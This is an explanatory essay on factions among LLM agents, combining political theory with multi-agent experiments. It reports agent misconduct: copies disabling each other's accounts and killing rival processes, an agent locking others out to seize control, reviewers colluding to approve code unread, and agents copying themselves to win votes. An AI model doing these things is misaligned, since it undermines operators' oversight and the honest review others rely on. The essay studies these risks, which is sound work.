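# Do factions among AI agents stabilise or destabilise the group?

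## What is a faction of AI agents, and what would make a group stable?

A faction of AI agents is a lasting subgroup whose members share an identity or an aim and side with one another more than with other agents in the group. Software developers already run AI agents in teams, and researchers have set groups of them to trade, play games and draft constitutions. Factions may form in any of these groups. James Madison's 1787 definition of "faction" included harm to others. Whether factions make a group more stable is an old question in politics that is new for AI agents, and the answer depends a good deal on what "stable" means.

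### What an agent is

The agents discussed here run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. A model alone only answers, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it works in a loop, in which it plans a step towards its goal, acts through a tool (for example, to edit a file or search the web), observes the result, and plans again. Ordinary software runs the loop and supplies the tools and memory. An operator can start the same set-up many times, and each running copy is a separate agent with its own context, which is the text the model receives as input before each step.

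Several agents form a multi-agent system when one agent's behaviour can depend on another's. The link may be a message in plain English, a structured request between programs, or a file that both can read and write. Christine Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the research group AI Digest, in which 27 agents share a group chat, email and documents. Each agent starts a session with a prompt containing its identity, its current goal, the recent chat and its own memory file. It takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it chooses what to add to the memory file. So an alliance between two of these agents can last into the next week only if some trace of it survives, whether in a memory file, in the chat, or in a label that every prompt repeats.

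Designers also decide which agents can message each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements. In a hub, one agent hands out sub-tasks and collects the results. In a swarm, agents talk freely about a shared problem. In a "task force", each agent has a standing job of its own. Factions have little room to form in a hub, because the agents doing the sub-tasks may be unable to message each other.

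### Why copies of one model are so alike

Nine copies of one model all have the same training, whereas nine engineers on a committee would each bring a different career. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes individual agents as "low variance" because they differ only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model, and tend to act alike when these match. In one trial, 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

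Running one model many times does not reproduce the variety found in a group of people. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rate a person's ability from 1 to 5 after reading sentences about everyday tasks that contained "even" or "only". The people's ratings for the "only" sentences averaged 4.31, while the model rated every one of them 5 on all 20 runs, even with the usual randomness switched on. People differ because they read a sentence differently, whereas runs of a model differ only by noise around one fixed judgment. This was a small study of a single model, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found less variety among agents than among people, and suggests that combining different agent set-ups helps. The relative spread of choices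 was 0.200 among people, 0.109 for a single agent set-up and 0.179 for a population assembled from different set-ups.

Mixing models from different makers helps, though perhaps less than hoped. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions, where many answers are acceptable. The 50 most similar answers to a question came, on average, from about eight different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of this similarity is to be expected when models answer the same prompt, although some remained after they allowed for that. Models do differ in strategy. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026),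 in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play a game about racing to develop AI, and models that took risks about equally often still reacted differently to their opponents' moves.

These similarities exist before the agents communicate. Conversation makes the agents more alike through conformity, which means moving towards the majority's position because it is the majority's. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents that could see others' recommendations drifted from their independent judgment about nine times as far as people had in an earlier experiment on music downloads, and about four times as far when the social influence was strong. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. One of the stronger models, GPT-5, came close to the human level.

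A faction requires agents to side with each other. Three agents may vote alike only because they share a training history or are copying the majority, so matching votes alone don't show that they are a faction.

### Nine agents choose a design

Suppose nine coding agents must decide whether to build an online shop as one large program or as a set of small services that exchange messages. An option needs five votes to win, and the agents will make other decisions over the next few weeks.

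If five agents prefer the single program and four prefer the services, but the next vote, on which programming language to use, splits the nine along quite different lines, the agents simply disagree. If eight favour the services and the ninth objects because the services lost customers' orders in a test it ran, the ninth is dissenting, which means openly stating a position that differs from the majority's. Its objection ends if the others fix the fault.

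Now suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 run on the same model family (a line of models such as Qwen or Gemma), and all nine agents know it. The three vote together on the design, then on the language, then on who reviews whose code. When agent 2 makes a proposal, agents 1 and 3 endorse it before anyone else has replied. These three are a faction. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) defines factionalism as the tendency of agents to organise into groups that share an identity. It distinguishes this from homophily, the tendency to contact or agree with those who are like oneself. A faction requires homophily, but the group must also split into blocs that match the identities, which researchers can check in the message logs.

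Agents 4 and 5 instead form a coalition, meaning that they join forces for a purpose and may do so only once. Agent 4 cares about the language and agent 5 about the design, so they trade votes, and a week later they are on opposite sides.

Agents 6 and 7 have orders to check each other's code independently, but they agree in a private channel to approve it unread. This is collusion, which means coordination that benefits the agents involved at others' expense when they were meant to compete or act independently. Collusion takes only two agents and need not last. A faction that campaigns in the open is not colluding.

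Finally, polarisation describes the whole population. The group has polarised if the five and the four move further apart with every round, or stay apart, even if no member of either camp ever helps another.

Organisation helps dissent persist, and gives dissenters mutual support and a shared identity. If agents 1, 2 and 3 had held the objection in the lost-orders example, instead of the ninth agent alone, one careless summary could not have erased it, because it would be in three memory files. Agent 2 could also rerun agent 1's test, and no objector would face unanimous opposition, which matters because these models drift so easily towards a majority. The three would also share an identity, so each would know whom to back before hearing the argument.

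A common identity keeps agents united behind an objection whether the objection is right or wrong. Once agent 3 would endorse anything agent 1 proposed, agent 3's endorsement is no longer evidence about the design. If the two run on the same model, the endorsement was weak evidence even before that.

### Assigned and emergent factions

A designer can create a faction on purpose, for instance by instructing three of the nine agents to defend one design together through every round. But telling agents to be a team does not ensure that they act as one. In its game-building trials, Anthropic compared three prompts: one only told agents to form teams, one specified the kinds of team (core programming, artistic direction, play testing), and one put a "CEO" agent in charge. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad in all three versions.

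Other factions form without anyone asking for them. Del Giudice and colleagues gave mixed groups of nine or more agents a common task and showed them which model family each belonged to. The groups split into blocs along those labels, although nothing in the task rewarded it. Agents can also organise themselves without taking sides, and a division of labour alone does not make them a faction. The same researchers mention an incident that the evaluation organisation METR reported in 2026. Roughly 700 of about 1,200 independently launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles and task assignments that nobody had designed.

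In a case between these two, a designer assigns the goals and the hostility emerges on its own. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing their work. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to find and kill rival processes. Three single agents are too few to form factions, but the trial shows that using identical models does not prevent rivalry when their instructions clash.

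### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wanted them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal and still fail to act together. To demonstrate this, researchers trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had them make way for an emergency vehicle. Drivers pull over to the right under one convention and to the left under the other. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

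Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for the rest. The definition is deliberately broad, covering wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a shared fishery. It also covers the three copies killing each other's processes.

In collusion, the agents' cooperation is itself the problem. The classic setting is a market. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues note that collusion is usually called explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. They doubt that this distinction will work well for agents whose communication may look nothing like ours.

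A faction can contribute to any of these failures. Blocs with a common goal may spend many rounds failing to agree, blocs with rival goals may sabotage each other, and a bloc that controls code review may approve its own work without proper scrutiny. But suppose all nine agents are copies of one model and agree within seconds on the design that loses orders. They share a goal and act together without having made a pact. This failure doesn't fit the scheme well, and Hammond and colleagues treat such correlated failures separately, among the conditions that make a system risky. An organised opposition would help most in this case.

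### Four meanings of "stable"

In their 2025 report Reid and colleagues imagine a power cut in which the agent that manages the grid announces that a substation is "now stable". It means that the substation is no longer about to fail. The agent in charge of public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use electricity as normal, and the surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout. Arguments about factions invite the same slip, because a group of agents can be stable in at least four senses:

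1. It reaches decisions. The nine agents settle on a design and get on with building it.
2. It corrects its errors. If the design loses orders, they notice and change it.
3. It resists capture. No handful of agents gains control over the rest, for instance by deciding whose code passes review.
4. It avoids damaging conflict and overload. The agents do not delete each other's work or swamp the machines they share.

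Nine copies that immediately agree on the wrong design are stable in the first sense but not in the second. A group in the AI Village was similarly decisive but mistaken during a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs. Kozobarich reports that one agent, DeepSeek, thought it saw a hidden message in the untidy indentation of another agent's code. There was no message, but the group voted the innocent agent out. It also voted out an agent that had suffered a technical failure. When a human administrator explained the failure the next day, the agents acknowledged the explanation but let their vote stand.

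Endless revision can take time away from a group's main task. Kozobarich also describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

A group can also be peaceful without being resistant to capture. In many runs of Anthropic's three-language experiment, one agent ended the fighting by locking the others out of the machine, which left it in sole control of the result. With two of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Reid and colleagues call a quieter version "substrate capture", in which a few agents gain outsized influence over the shared medium's rewards,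 checks or norms. A group in that condition may look calm and decide quickly.

A group without factions can also be unstable in the fourth sense. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. There were no factions, but each agent arrived at the same strategy of repeatedly asking the system to accept its own jobs, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

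## Do political arguments for tolerating factions apply to AI agents?

Political writers have mostly regarded factions as harmful. Among those who argued for tolerating them, James Madison thought that having many factions would stop any one of them from taking over, and John Stuart Mill thought that opponents would find each other's mistakes. Both arguments depend on facts about people that often don't hold for AI agents, most obviously that people can't be copied.

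### Hume's kinds of party

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Parties in General* that people should detest the founders of factions as much as they honour the founders of states, because factions make laws powerless and turn fellow citizens into enemies. He added that factions grow best in free governments, where they infect the legislature, the only body that could eliminate them.

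Hume sorted factions by what holds them together. Personal factions rest on friendship or hostility between people. Real factions rest on a difference of interest (nobles against commoners), of principle (one religious doctrine against another) or of affection, meaning loyalty to a family or person the members want as ruler. He found factions of interest the most excusable. Factions of abstract principle puzzled him, because he thought two people with different beliefs about God should be able to pass each other as easily as two travellers on a wide road.

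Personal factions need almost no cause. Racing fans in the Greek empire split over team colours, and Hume blames their feud for ruining the state. In Rome, the Pollia tribe alone voted to put the men of Tusculum to death, and a quarrel between the Pollia and the Papiria then affected elections for nearly three hundred years. A party with a real cause can also outlive it. The Guelfs of Italy began as the pope's party and the Ghibellines as the emperor's, but a later pope allied with the Ghibellines.

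Del Giudice and colleagues saw blocs form along model-family labels, and these look a lot like the racing colours. Suppose instead that the operator of the nine coding agents tells three of them to keep running costs down and another three to protect customers' data. These agents will probably disagree about the design of the shop. The operator can learn something about the trade-off between cost and security from their disagreement, but would learn only which agents have which label from a bloc that forms around a label.

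Hume also warned against mistaking quiet for harmony. He wrote that under a despot the stronger group oppresses the weaker without resistance, which produces "a seeming tranquillity" similar to the calm in a captured group of agents.

### Madison's case for having many factions

Madison also started from a dislike of factions in *The Federalist 10*, a November 1787 newspaper essay supporting the proposed US Constitution. He defined a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that runs against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. This definition makes every faction harmful, so three agents that stick together behind a correct objection would not be one.

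Madison argued that a state should control the effects of faction because it cannot acceptably remove the causes. It could remove them by abolishing liberty, but he called that remedy "worse than the disease", like abolishing air because it feeds fire. It could also try to give every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, but he thought this impossible because people reason imperfectly, favour themselves and own different amounts of property. Creditors and debtors, for example, will always see a law about debts differently.

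A majority can vote down a minority faction. The faction can still "clog the administration" and even convulse society, but it cannot carry out its plans legally. Madison worried much more about a majority faction, because it can oppress everyone else through ordinary votes. He did not expect morality or religion to restrain it, since both lose force as more people act together.

His remedy was a large republic, which contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive to oppress others. If it does, its members will have trouble finding out how many they are and acting together. People with dishonest plans also trust each other less when more of them must agree.

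This argument is for many factions spread over a large country. It gives little support for tolerating two big blocs, and none for tolerating factions in small groups. Madison held that a "pure Democracy", in which a small number of citizens assemble and govern in person, has no cure for faction. Nine agents in a shared chat are much closer to that than to the United States. Adding a thousand agents wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because Madison's protection came partly from the difficulty of organising across a continent, and agents in a shared channel can count their supporters in seconds.

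Madison's argument by elimination also works differently for agents. An operator can abolish their liberty to organise by using a hub in which they cannot message each other. Running every agent on the same model roughly achieves the cure Madison thought impossible, which was to give every member the same opinions. The agents' interests may still differ, as with Anthropic's three copies, which fought because their instructions clashed. But an operator who also gives them all the same instructions has come close to removing the causes of faction. Mill's essay, unlike Madison's, offers a reason to think this would be wrong.

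*The Federalist 51*, from February 1788, adds an account of motives, and begins with the branches of government. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written it, but internal evidence points to Madison.) It argues that a written rule will not keep each branch in its place, so the officials of each need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Each branch should also have as little say as possible over the appointment and pay of the others' officials.

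Madison's essay then describes two ways to protect a minority from a majority. One is a power that does not depend on the majority, such as a hereditary king. Madison thought this precarious, because the king might side with the majority or turn on everyone. The other is to include so many kinds of citizen that an unjust majority rarely forms. AI agents normally work under the first arrangement, since a human operator can overrule any vote. An operator who reads the logs can protect a lone objector without help from any faction. Madison's case for factions is therefore strongest when there are too many agents, working too fast, for anyone to read the logs.

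### Mill on the use of opponents

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even a single person who disagrees with all mankind should be free to speak. He thought that silencing an opinion harms the people who silence it more than the person who holds it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to correct a mistake, and if it is wrong, they lose the clearer understanding that comes from seeing it refuted.

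Mill gave four grounds for this. The silenced opinion may be true. It may be false but still contain part of the truth, which he thought the most common case. Even if the accepted opinion is wholly true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it. In time, they may also repeat the words without understanding what they mean.

Mill's concern with truth applies easily to agents, because an objection about lost orders can be right, or partly right, whoever raises it. His worry about dead beliefs is harder to apply, because he was thinking of creeds that people inherit from their parents. But memory files could have a similar effect. An agent that saves the rule "use one large program" without the reason for it will not notice when the reason no longer applies.

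Mill trusted discussion because he thought people can correct their mistakes once they hear the facts and arguments. This requires them to change their minds for good reasons, and in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) doubt that today's AI assistants do so. They distinguish revising a view because of new evidence or argument from giving in because the other side insists. In a small test on contested moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both shifted readily towards the user's opinion and did poorly at revising their views on principle. The test involved conversations between an assistant and a user, but an agent that yields to an insistent user may well yield to an insistent bloc. A bloc could then win by repeating its claim, whether or not the claim was correct.

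Mill also valued organised parties. He wrote that healthy politics needs both a party of order and a party of progress, and that each keeps the other "within the limits of reason and sanity" largely by opposing it. He thought the minority party deserves encouragement because it represents interests that are neglected at the time.

Mill conceded, however, that free discussion does not cure sectarianism and often makes it worse, since partisans reject a truth more fiercely when an opponent states it. Calmer bystanders benefit from hearing both sides, but in a group of nine agents it isn't obvious who they are. If every agent belongs to a bloc and votes, Mill's argument gives no reason to expect that their quarrel will improve the decision. For his argument to apply, some agents must be outside the blocs, or a person must read both cases and decide.

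### Adversaries and enemies

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, writing around 2000, accepted that partisans would stay partisans and asked how they should regard each other. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (Pournaki and Olbrich, 2026) summarises her distinction between enemies, who deny that the other side has any right to take part, and adversaries, who accept that right but may fight passionately over what to do. Mouffe thinks every "us" needs a "them", so politics cannot get rid of opposition, but it can turn enemies into adversaries.

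Pournaki and Olbrich measured a related distinction. They used a language model to sort more than 17 million German tweets from trending topics by whether the writer antagonised someone (treated them as an enemy or a threat, or showed contempt), criticised them, or did neither. About a third of the tweets antagonised someone. Members of a political camp passed on antagonistic and critical tweets up to twice as often as tweets that did neither. Their "criticism" is calmer than what Mouffe has in mind, since she doesn't object to heated conflict.

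Researchers could sort agents' messages in much the same way. "Agent 4's design loses orders" is a criticism, while "agent 4 is sabotaging us" treats agent 4 as an enemy. Anthropic's three copies soon saw one another as enemies, without any evidence of malice. Agents that start as adversaries may therefore come to treat one another as enemies.

### Sunstein's case against like-minded groups

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) argues that discussion tends to move a group towards a more extreme point in the direction its members already favoured. For example, people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives the example of a group whose members rate the chance that a product will sell well on a scale from 0 to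 8. If their median is 6 before they talk, the group will usually settle on 7, and if it is 3, they will usually settle on 2.

Sunstein, in *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, describes an experiment in Colorado in which liberals and conservatives discussed political questions. The liberals favoured an international treaty on global warming beforehand and favoured it more strongly afterwards, while the conservatives went from slightly negative to strongly opposed. Sunstein attributes this to the pooling of information and peer pressure. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members can offer lean that way too, and members who doubt the conclusion feel pressure to go along. In *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (2019) also describes a selection effect called "exit", in which members who dislike the group's direction leave and those who remain are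 more extreme still.

A faction with its own private channel is this kind of group. If agents 1, 2 and 3 discuss the design privately before every vote, Sunstein's law predicts that they will come to the vote with a firmer position than any of them started with, whether or not that position is right.

But the law applies to majorities as well as minorities. Nine agents that all lean towards the single program are also a like-minded group, and they have no opponents. An operator who breaks up every faction to prevent polarisation may be left with one large faction. Sunstein (2000) also notes that groups do not systematically polarise in discussions run by the political scientist James Fishkin, where participants receive material with the competing claims on each issue. The danger seems to come from hearing only one side, as Mill also thought. This is a stronger objection to factions that talk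 in private than to factions that have to argue in front of everyone.

Pooling arguments should matter less among copies of one model, because each copy has few arguments that the others lack. Conformity could matter more, given how far agents drift towards a visible majority. The human results cannot settle whether groups of agents become more extreme, so this needs to be tested in experiments with agents.

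### What writers on AI have taken from Madison

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, three researchers in a Google team, make the most direct appeal to this tradition in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They expect advanced AI to be a society of billions of agents rather than a single enormous mind. Models are usually taught to behave by training on people's ratings of their answers, which the researchers compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents, and they propose institutions instead. A courtroom works because judge, lawyer and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and the researchers want similar roles for agents.

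They cite the American founders for the principle that "power must check power", so nothing powerful should regulate itself. In one of their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. In another, a judicial AI checks whether the executive branch's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They call conflict among agents "not a bug but a resource" and argue that designers should build it in.

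Their empirical support is indirect. In their earlier work on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they found that the models' written reasoning contained something like a debate, with questions and corrections from several viewpoints. When they strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems went up. This is good evidence that disagreement can help to catch errors, but weak evidence for factions, because the viewpoints exist inside one model for the length of one problem. These results don't show whether lasting groups of agents would resist capture or avoid damaging conflict.

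Evans and colleagues want auditors with fixed duties and conflict that designers can start and end as the problem requires, rather than lasting factions. This arrangement is closer to Madison's separate branches of government than to his competing interests. Someone could accept the whole proposal and still see three agents that always vote together as a problem.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) has a section called "A Madisonian Architecture for AI", but it is about how four powers in society can check each other: the people, the state, business firms and, as the fourth, AI systems. The paper's proposals include a local veto over the use of AI, time limits on its authority, and oversight bodies that can demand documents. Even if all of these were adopted, there might still be no rule about what agents may do to each other.

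### Testing the analogy premise by premise

To carry the argument for tolerating factions over from people to agents, one needs at least four premises:

1. Members of the group make different mistakes, so one faction can see what another misses.
2. The count of votes reflects a number of independent persons.
3. Losers accept a result because they may win later.
4. Rivals gain by exposing one another's faults.

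If all four hold, a group with several factions will probably correct more errors and be harder to capture than a group with none.

#### Do agents make different mistakes?

Copies that read the same files tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each of the nine agents has a one-in-five chance of overlooking the lost orders. If they err independently, the chance that all nine overlook them is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. If they are copies that always err together, the chance is one in five. If they are split into three blocs, each consisting of copies of a different model, and the three models err independently, the chance is 0.2³, or one in 125.

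Real models from different makers are not fully independent. They often give the same wrong answer, so the true benefit would be smaller. The benefit still comes from differences among the agents, so dividing nine copies into a red team and a blue team leaves the chance at one in five, unless the teams look at different things. A bloc that has run a test nobody else has run can catch the fault even if it uses the same model as everyone else. The premise can hold for agents, but a designer has to make it hold by varying the models, the information or the tests. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention a hypothesis that different language models are converging on similar internal representations, which would make this harder in the long run.

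#### Does a head count mean anything?

The analogy is weakest here because agents can copy themselves. Madison could rely on the majority to defeat a minority faction because a faction cannot create citizens. Evans and colleagues point out that agents can already split into copies, hand out sub-tasks and recombine the results. In a group of nine, if agents 1, 2 and 3 can start four more copies of themselves, they hold seven of the thirteen votes and can take control without breaking the voting rules. The other six can also copy themselves, but then the side with more computing power wins, and the copying may well overload the machines they share.

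Copying also undoes the remedy of size. More citizens meant more kinds of interest, whereas a million copies of one agent may add none.

The natural fix is to stop giving every agent a vote. The courtroom roles that Evans and colleagues describe would help, because a jury with twelve seats has twelve votes however many copies of an agent exist. But one model could fill all twelve seats. An operator could instead give each model family one vote, so that copying an agent adds no votes, but this would turn the family label, around which agents already tend to form blocs, into a political unit. Votes could also belong to the people the agents work for, who are the closest equivalent to Madison's citizens, but this doesn't help when nine agents all work for the same company.

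#### Do losers have a later?

Madison argued that in a society where the stronger faction can easily oppress the weaker, even powerful factions come to want a government that protects all parties, because they are uncertain of their own position. By the same reasoning, a party that loses an election has a reason to accept the result if it expects to win a later one.

Many agents have no future election to wait for, because an operator starts them for one task and shuts them down when it is finished. Such agents have nothing to gain from patience, and a majority of them has no reason to spare a minority that will never be able to retaliate. The political arguments apply better to agents with memory files, like those in the AI Village. But if the same six agents always outvote the same three, even they lack the uncertainty that Madison counted on.

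Agents may also accept a result because their training or instructions tell them to. That is enough for the group to reach decisions, but it does not restrain the winners, which was the other half of Madison's point. The operator would need a separate rule to protect the minority.

A future can also be a disadvantage, because it gives factions time to hold grudges. The Pollia and the Papiria kept one up for three centuries. An agent that forgets everything at the end of the task can't be won over with a promise, but it also can't hold last week's vote against anyone.

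#### Do rivals gain by exposing each other?

Politicians have an obvious motive to find fault with the other party. Agents' motives come from their training and instructions, so labelling two groups of agents as rivals does not give them a reason to criticise each other's work. An agent told to finish the shop by Friday gains nothing by reporting that a rival's code loses customers' orders. It may even do better by keeping quiet, like the two reviewers who agreed to approve each other's work unread.

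A designer can supply the motive by rewarding agents for the faults they find. The reward has to depend on someone else being able to reproduce the fault, for example by running a test that loses an order every time. If an accusation is enough to earn the reward, agents will make accusations. That is dangerous in a group already prone to suspicion, such as the AI Village, which voted out an innocent agent over untidy indentation.

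Madison thought officials need the means to resist and independence from those they check, as well as a motive. For agents, this would mean that a reviewing bloc can read the code and delay a release, and that the bloc under review does not choose its reviewers, write their instructions or control their share of computing power, which is roughly an agent's equivalent of a salary. Under these conditions, the premise may hold better for agents than for people, because a designer can specify the incentive directly, while a constitutional convention can only hope that officials will have it.

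### Protecting dissent for the group or for the agent

Most of Mill's chapter defends dissent for the sake of the listeners. This defence applies to AI agents whether or not they have interests of their own, since a group that ignores a correct warning about lost orders will lose orders either way. Madison also cared about the dissenters themselves. A majority that cancels debts wrongs the creditors, even if the economy benefits. This concern applies to AI agents only if they have interests that others could harm, which is an open question. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside when they call AI a power in society.

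The two reasons lead to different rules. If only the group's decisions matter, the operator can save agent 9's objection, let the others answer it, and shut agent 9 down. One objector is as good as fifty copies that raise the same objection. The operator can even do without sincere dissenters and assign an agent to argue the other side, as the Catholic Church did with the devil's advocate, whom Mill mentions with approval. These measures would not be enough if the protection were for the agent's own sake. Saving the objection would not compensate an agent that had a claim to be heard, and each of the fifty copies might have its own claim.

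Agents that represent people are an intermediate case, and one that may matter more in practice. If one bloc of agents negotiates for a building's tenants and another for its landlord, silencing the tenants' bloc wrongs the tenants. Because the protection is owed to people, Madison's arguments about minority rights apply almost unchanged, whether or not the agents themselves are owed any.

### Objecting and obstructing

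Mill defended the freedom to express an opinion, but not every act that the opinion might inspire. In a footnote, he argues that people should be fully free to discuss whether a citizen may kill a tyrant, but that the state may punish someone for inciting a particular killing if an overt act follows and has a probable connection with the incitement. Madison's phrase about clogging the administration also points to the difference between opinions and acts, since a minority that has lost the vote can still stop anything from getting done.

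Agents 1, 2 and 3 object when they publish their failed test, explain it, and vote against the design. They obstruct when they refuse to review any code until the others give in, or propose the same motion again after every defeat. Objections can help the group correct its errors, but obstruction keeps it from reaching decisions, so an argument for tolerating objections doesn't automatically justify tolerating obstruction.

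The boundary between dissent and obstruction is harder to draw for agents. Human dissenters need sleep, which limits how much of a meeting one person can take up. An agent can write a thousand pages of relevant objections overnight, and if the rules require the other agents to answer every page, speech alone can stop the work. A group can limit how many times it has to hear an opinion without breaking Mill's rule that nobody should silence one.

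A veto would let the minority block decisions as well as argue against them. Madison considered an absolute veto for the president but worried that the president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A bloc of agents would probably not lack firmness, and three agents with an absolute veto could keep the shop from ever opening. To save the orders, they might only need the power to delay a release for an hour while an agent from outside the bloc reruns the test.

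## Do AI agents form factions without being told to?

In several experiments, AI agents formed factions without being told to, even though they gained nothing by it. However, the agents in these experiments could see labels showing who belonged with whom. Some of the newest models do not take sides on their own, but they may still copy a group that already does.

### Groups that mean nothing

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel showed in 1970 that people favour their own group even when the group is meaningless. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes the standard experiment, known as the minimal-group task. Experimenters randomly assign people to Group A or Group B and ask each of them to divide something between two others, one from each group. The participants know only which group each recipient belongs to, yet they often give more to the one from their own. *Truth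 or Tribe* (2026) notes that people do this even when membership has no material consequences. It adapts the task to AI agents by using similar and dissimilar personalities instead of group labels.

Language models may have learned the same habit from human writing. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) found warmth towards "us" and hostility towards "them" in four collections of training text from the web. In 44 of the models tested, the warmth towards "us" was about as strong as the human average. Models trained further to follow instructions were less hostile to outsiders but favoured insiders as much as before.

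An operator may label agents by accident. Del Giudice and colleagues point out that an agent's model name can reach the other agents through a prompt, the agent's own name or a message header. They tested whether this changes how well a mixed group works together.

### Two games with nothing to fight over

The researchers used models from five families, Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. All are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Groups of nine drew on three families, groups of 12 on four, and groups of 25 on all five. Some groups had the same number of agents from each family, and others had more from one family (4, 3 and 2 agents, for example). All agents in a group had the same goal, and none had a personality, private aim or individual reward.

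In Leader Election, the group has to choose one agent to speak to humans on its behalf. Each round, every agent votes for a candidate, possibly itself, and sends its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes (seven of nine) within 20 rounds.

In Exclusion, the group wins by shrinking to the size of its smallest family, so nine agents in three equal families have to remove six. Each round, every agent names another agent to remove, and the group removes any agent that gets about two-thirds of the votes (six of nine). Groups of nine or 12 have 20 rounds, and groups of 25 have 30. An agent loses nothing by being removed, because the group wins or fails as a whole.

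The researchers then varied what the agents knew about one another. Unlabelled agents saw only numbered names, such as "agent_0". Labelled agents saw everyone's real model family, as in "agent_0 (Qwen)". Mislabelled agents saw shuffled families, so a Qwen model might be labelled as Gemma, both to itself and to the others. In another version, colours such as teal and coral replaced the family names. The researchers ran each configuration 50 times.

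### How to measure a faction

Del Giudice and colleagues first turn the log of each run into an agreement graph, a map of who agreed with whom. The link from agent i to agent j has a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = (rounds in which j's next vote matched the vote i had sent) ÷ (rounds in which i wrote to j)

If agent i wrote to agent j in four rounds, and j then matched i's vote in three of them, their link has a weight of 3/4. Dividing by the number of contacts prevents two agents from looking close just because they talk a lot.

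The next step is to measure homophily by dividing the average weight of links within a label by the average weight of links between labels. Nine agents in three equal families have 18 possible links within families and 54 between them, counting each direction separately. If the average weight is 0.5 within families and 0.2 between them, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that labels make no difference. Two agents that never make contact count as 0, so the ratio rises both when agents agree more with their own family and when they write mainly to it.

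A high ratio alone does not show that the group has split into blocs, so the researchers also run a standard algorithm that looks for communities, which are clusters of agents that often vote with one another and seldom with the rest. The algorithm does not use the labels. The researchers then compare the communities with the labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much knowing an agent's community helps in guessing its label, corrected for chance overlap. AMI is 1 if the communities and the labels divide the agents identically, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers call a configuration factional only if it passes statistical tests on both the ratio and AMI.

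An operator could apply this to the nine coding agents, whose votes and messages are all in the logs. If agents 1, 2 and 3 always match one another's votes, the algorithm will find them, but its output won't show whether they follow one another or reach the same view separately, as copies of one model often do. The shuffled labels in the experiment help distinguish these explanations.

### What happened when agents saw labels

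The table shows the range of AMI that Del Giudice and colleagues found across the different group sizes.

| What the agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled families, compared with the labels shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled families, compared with the real families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

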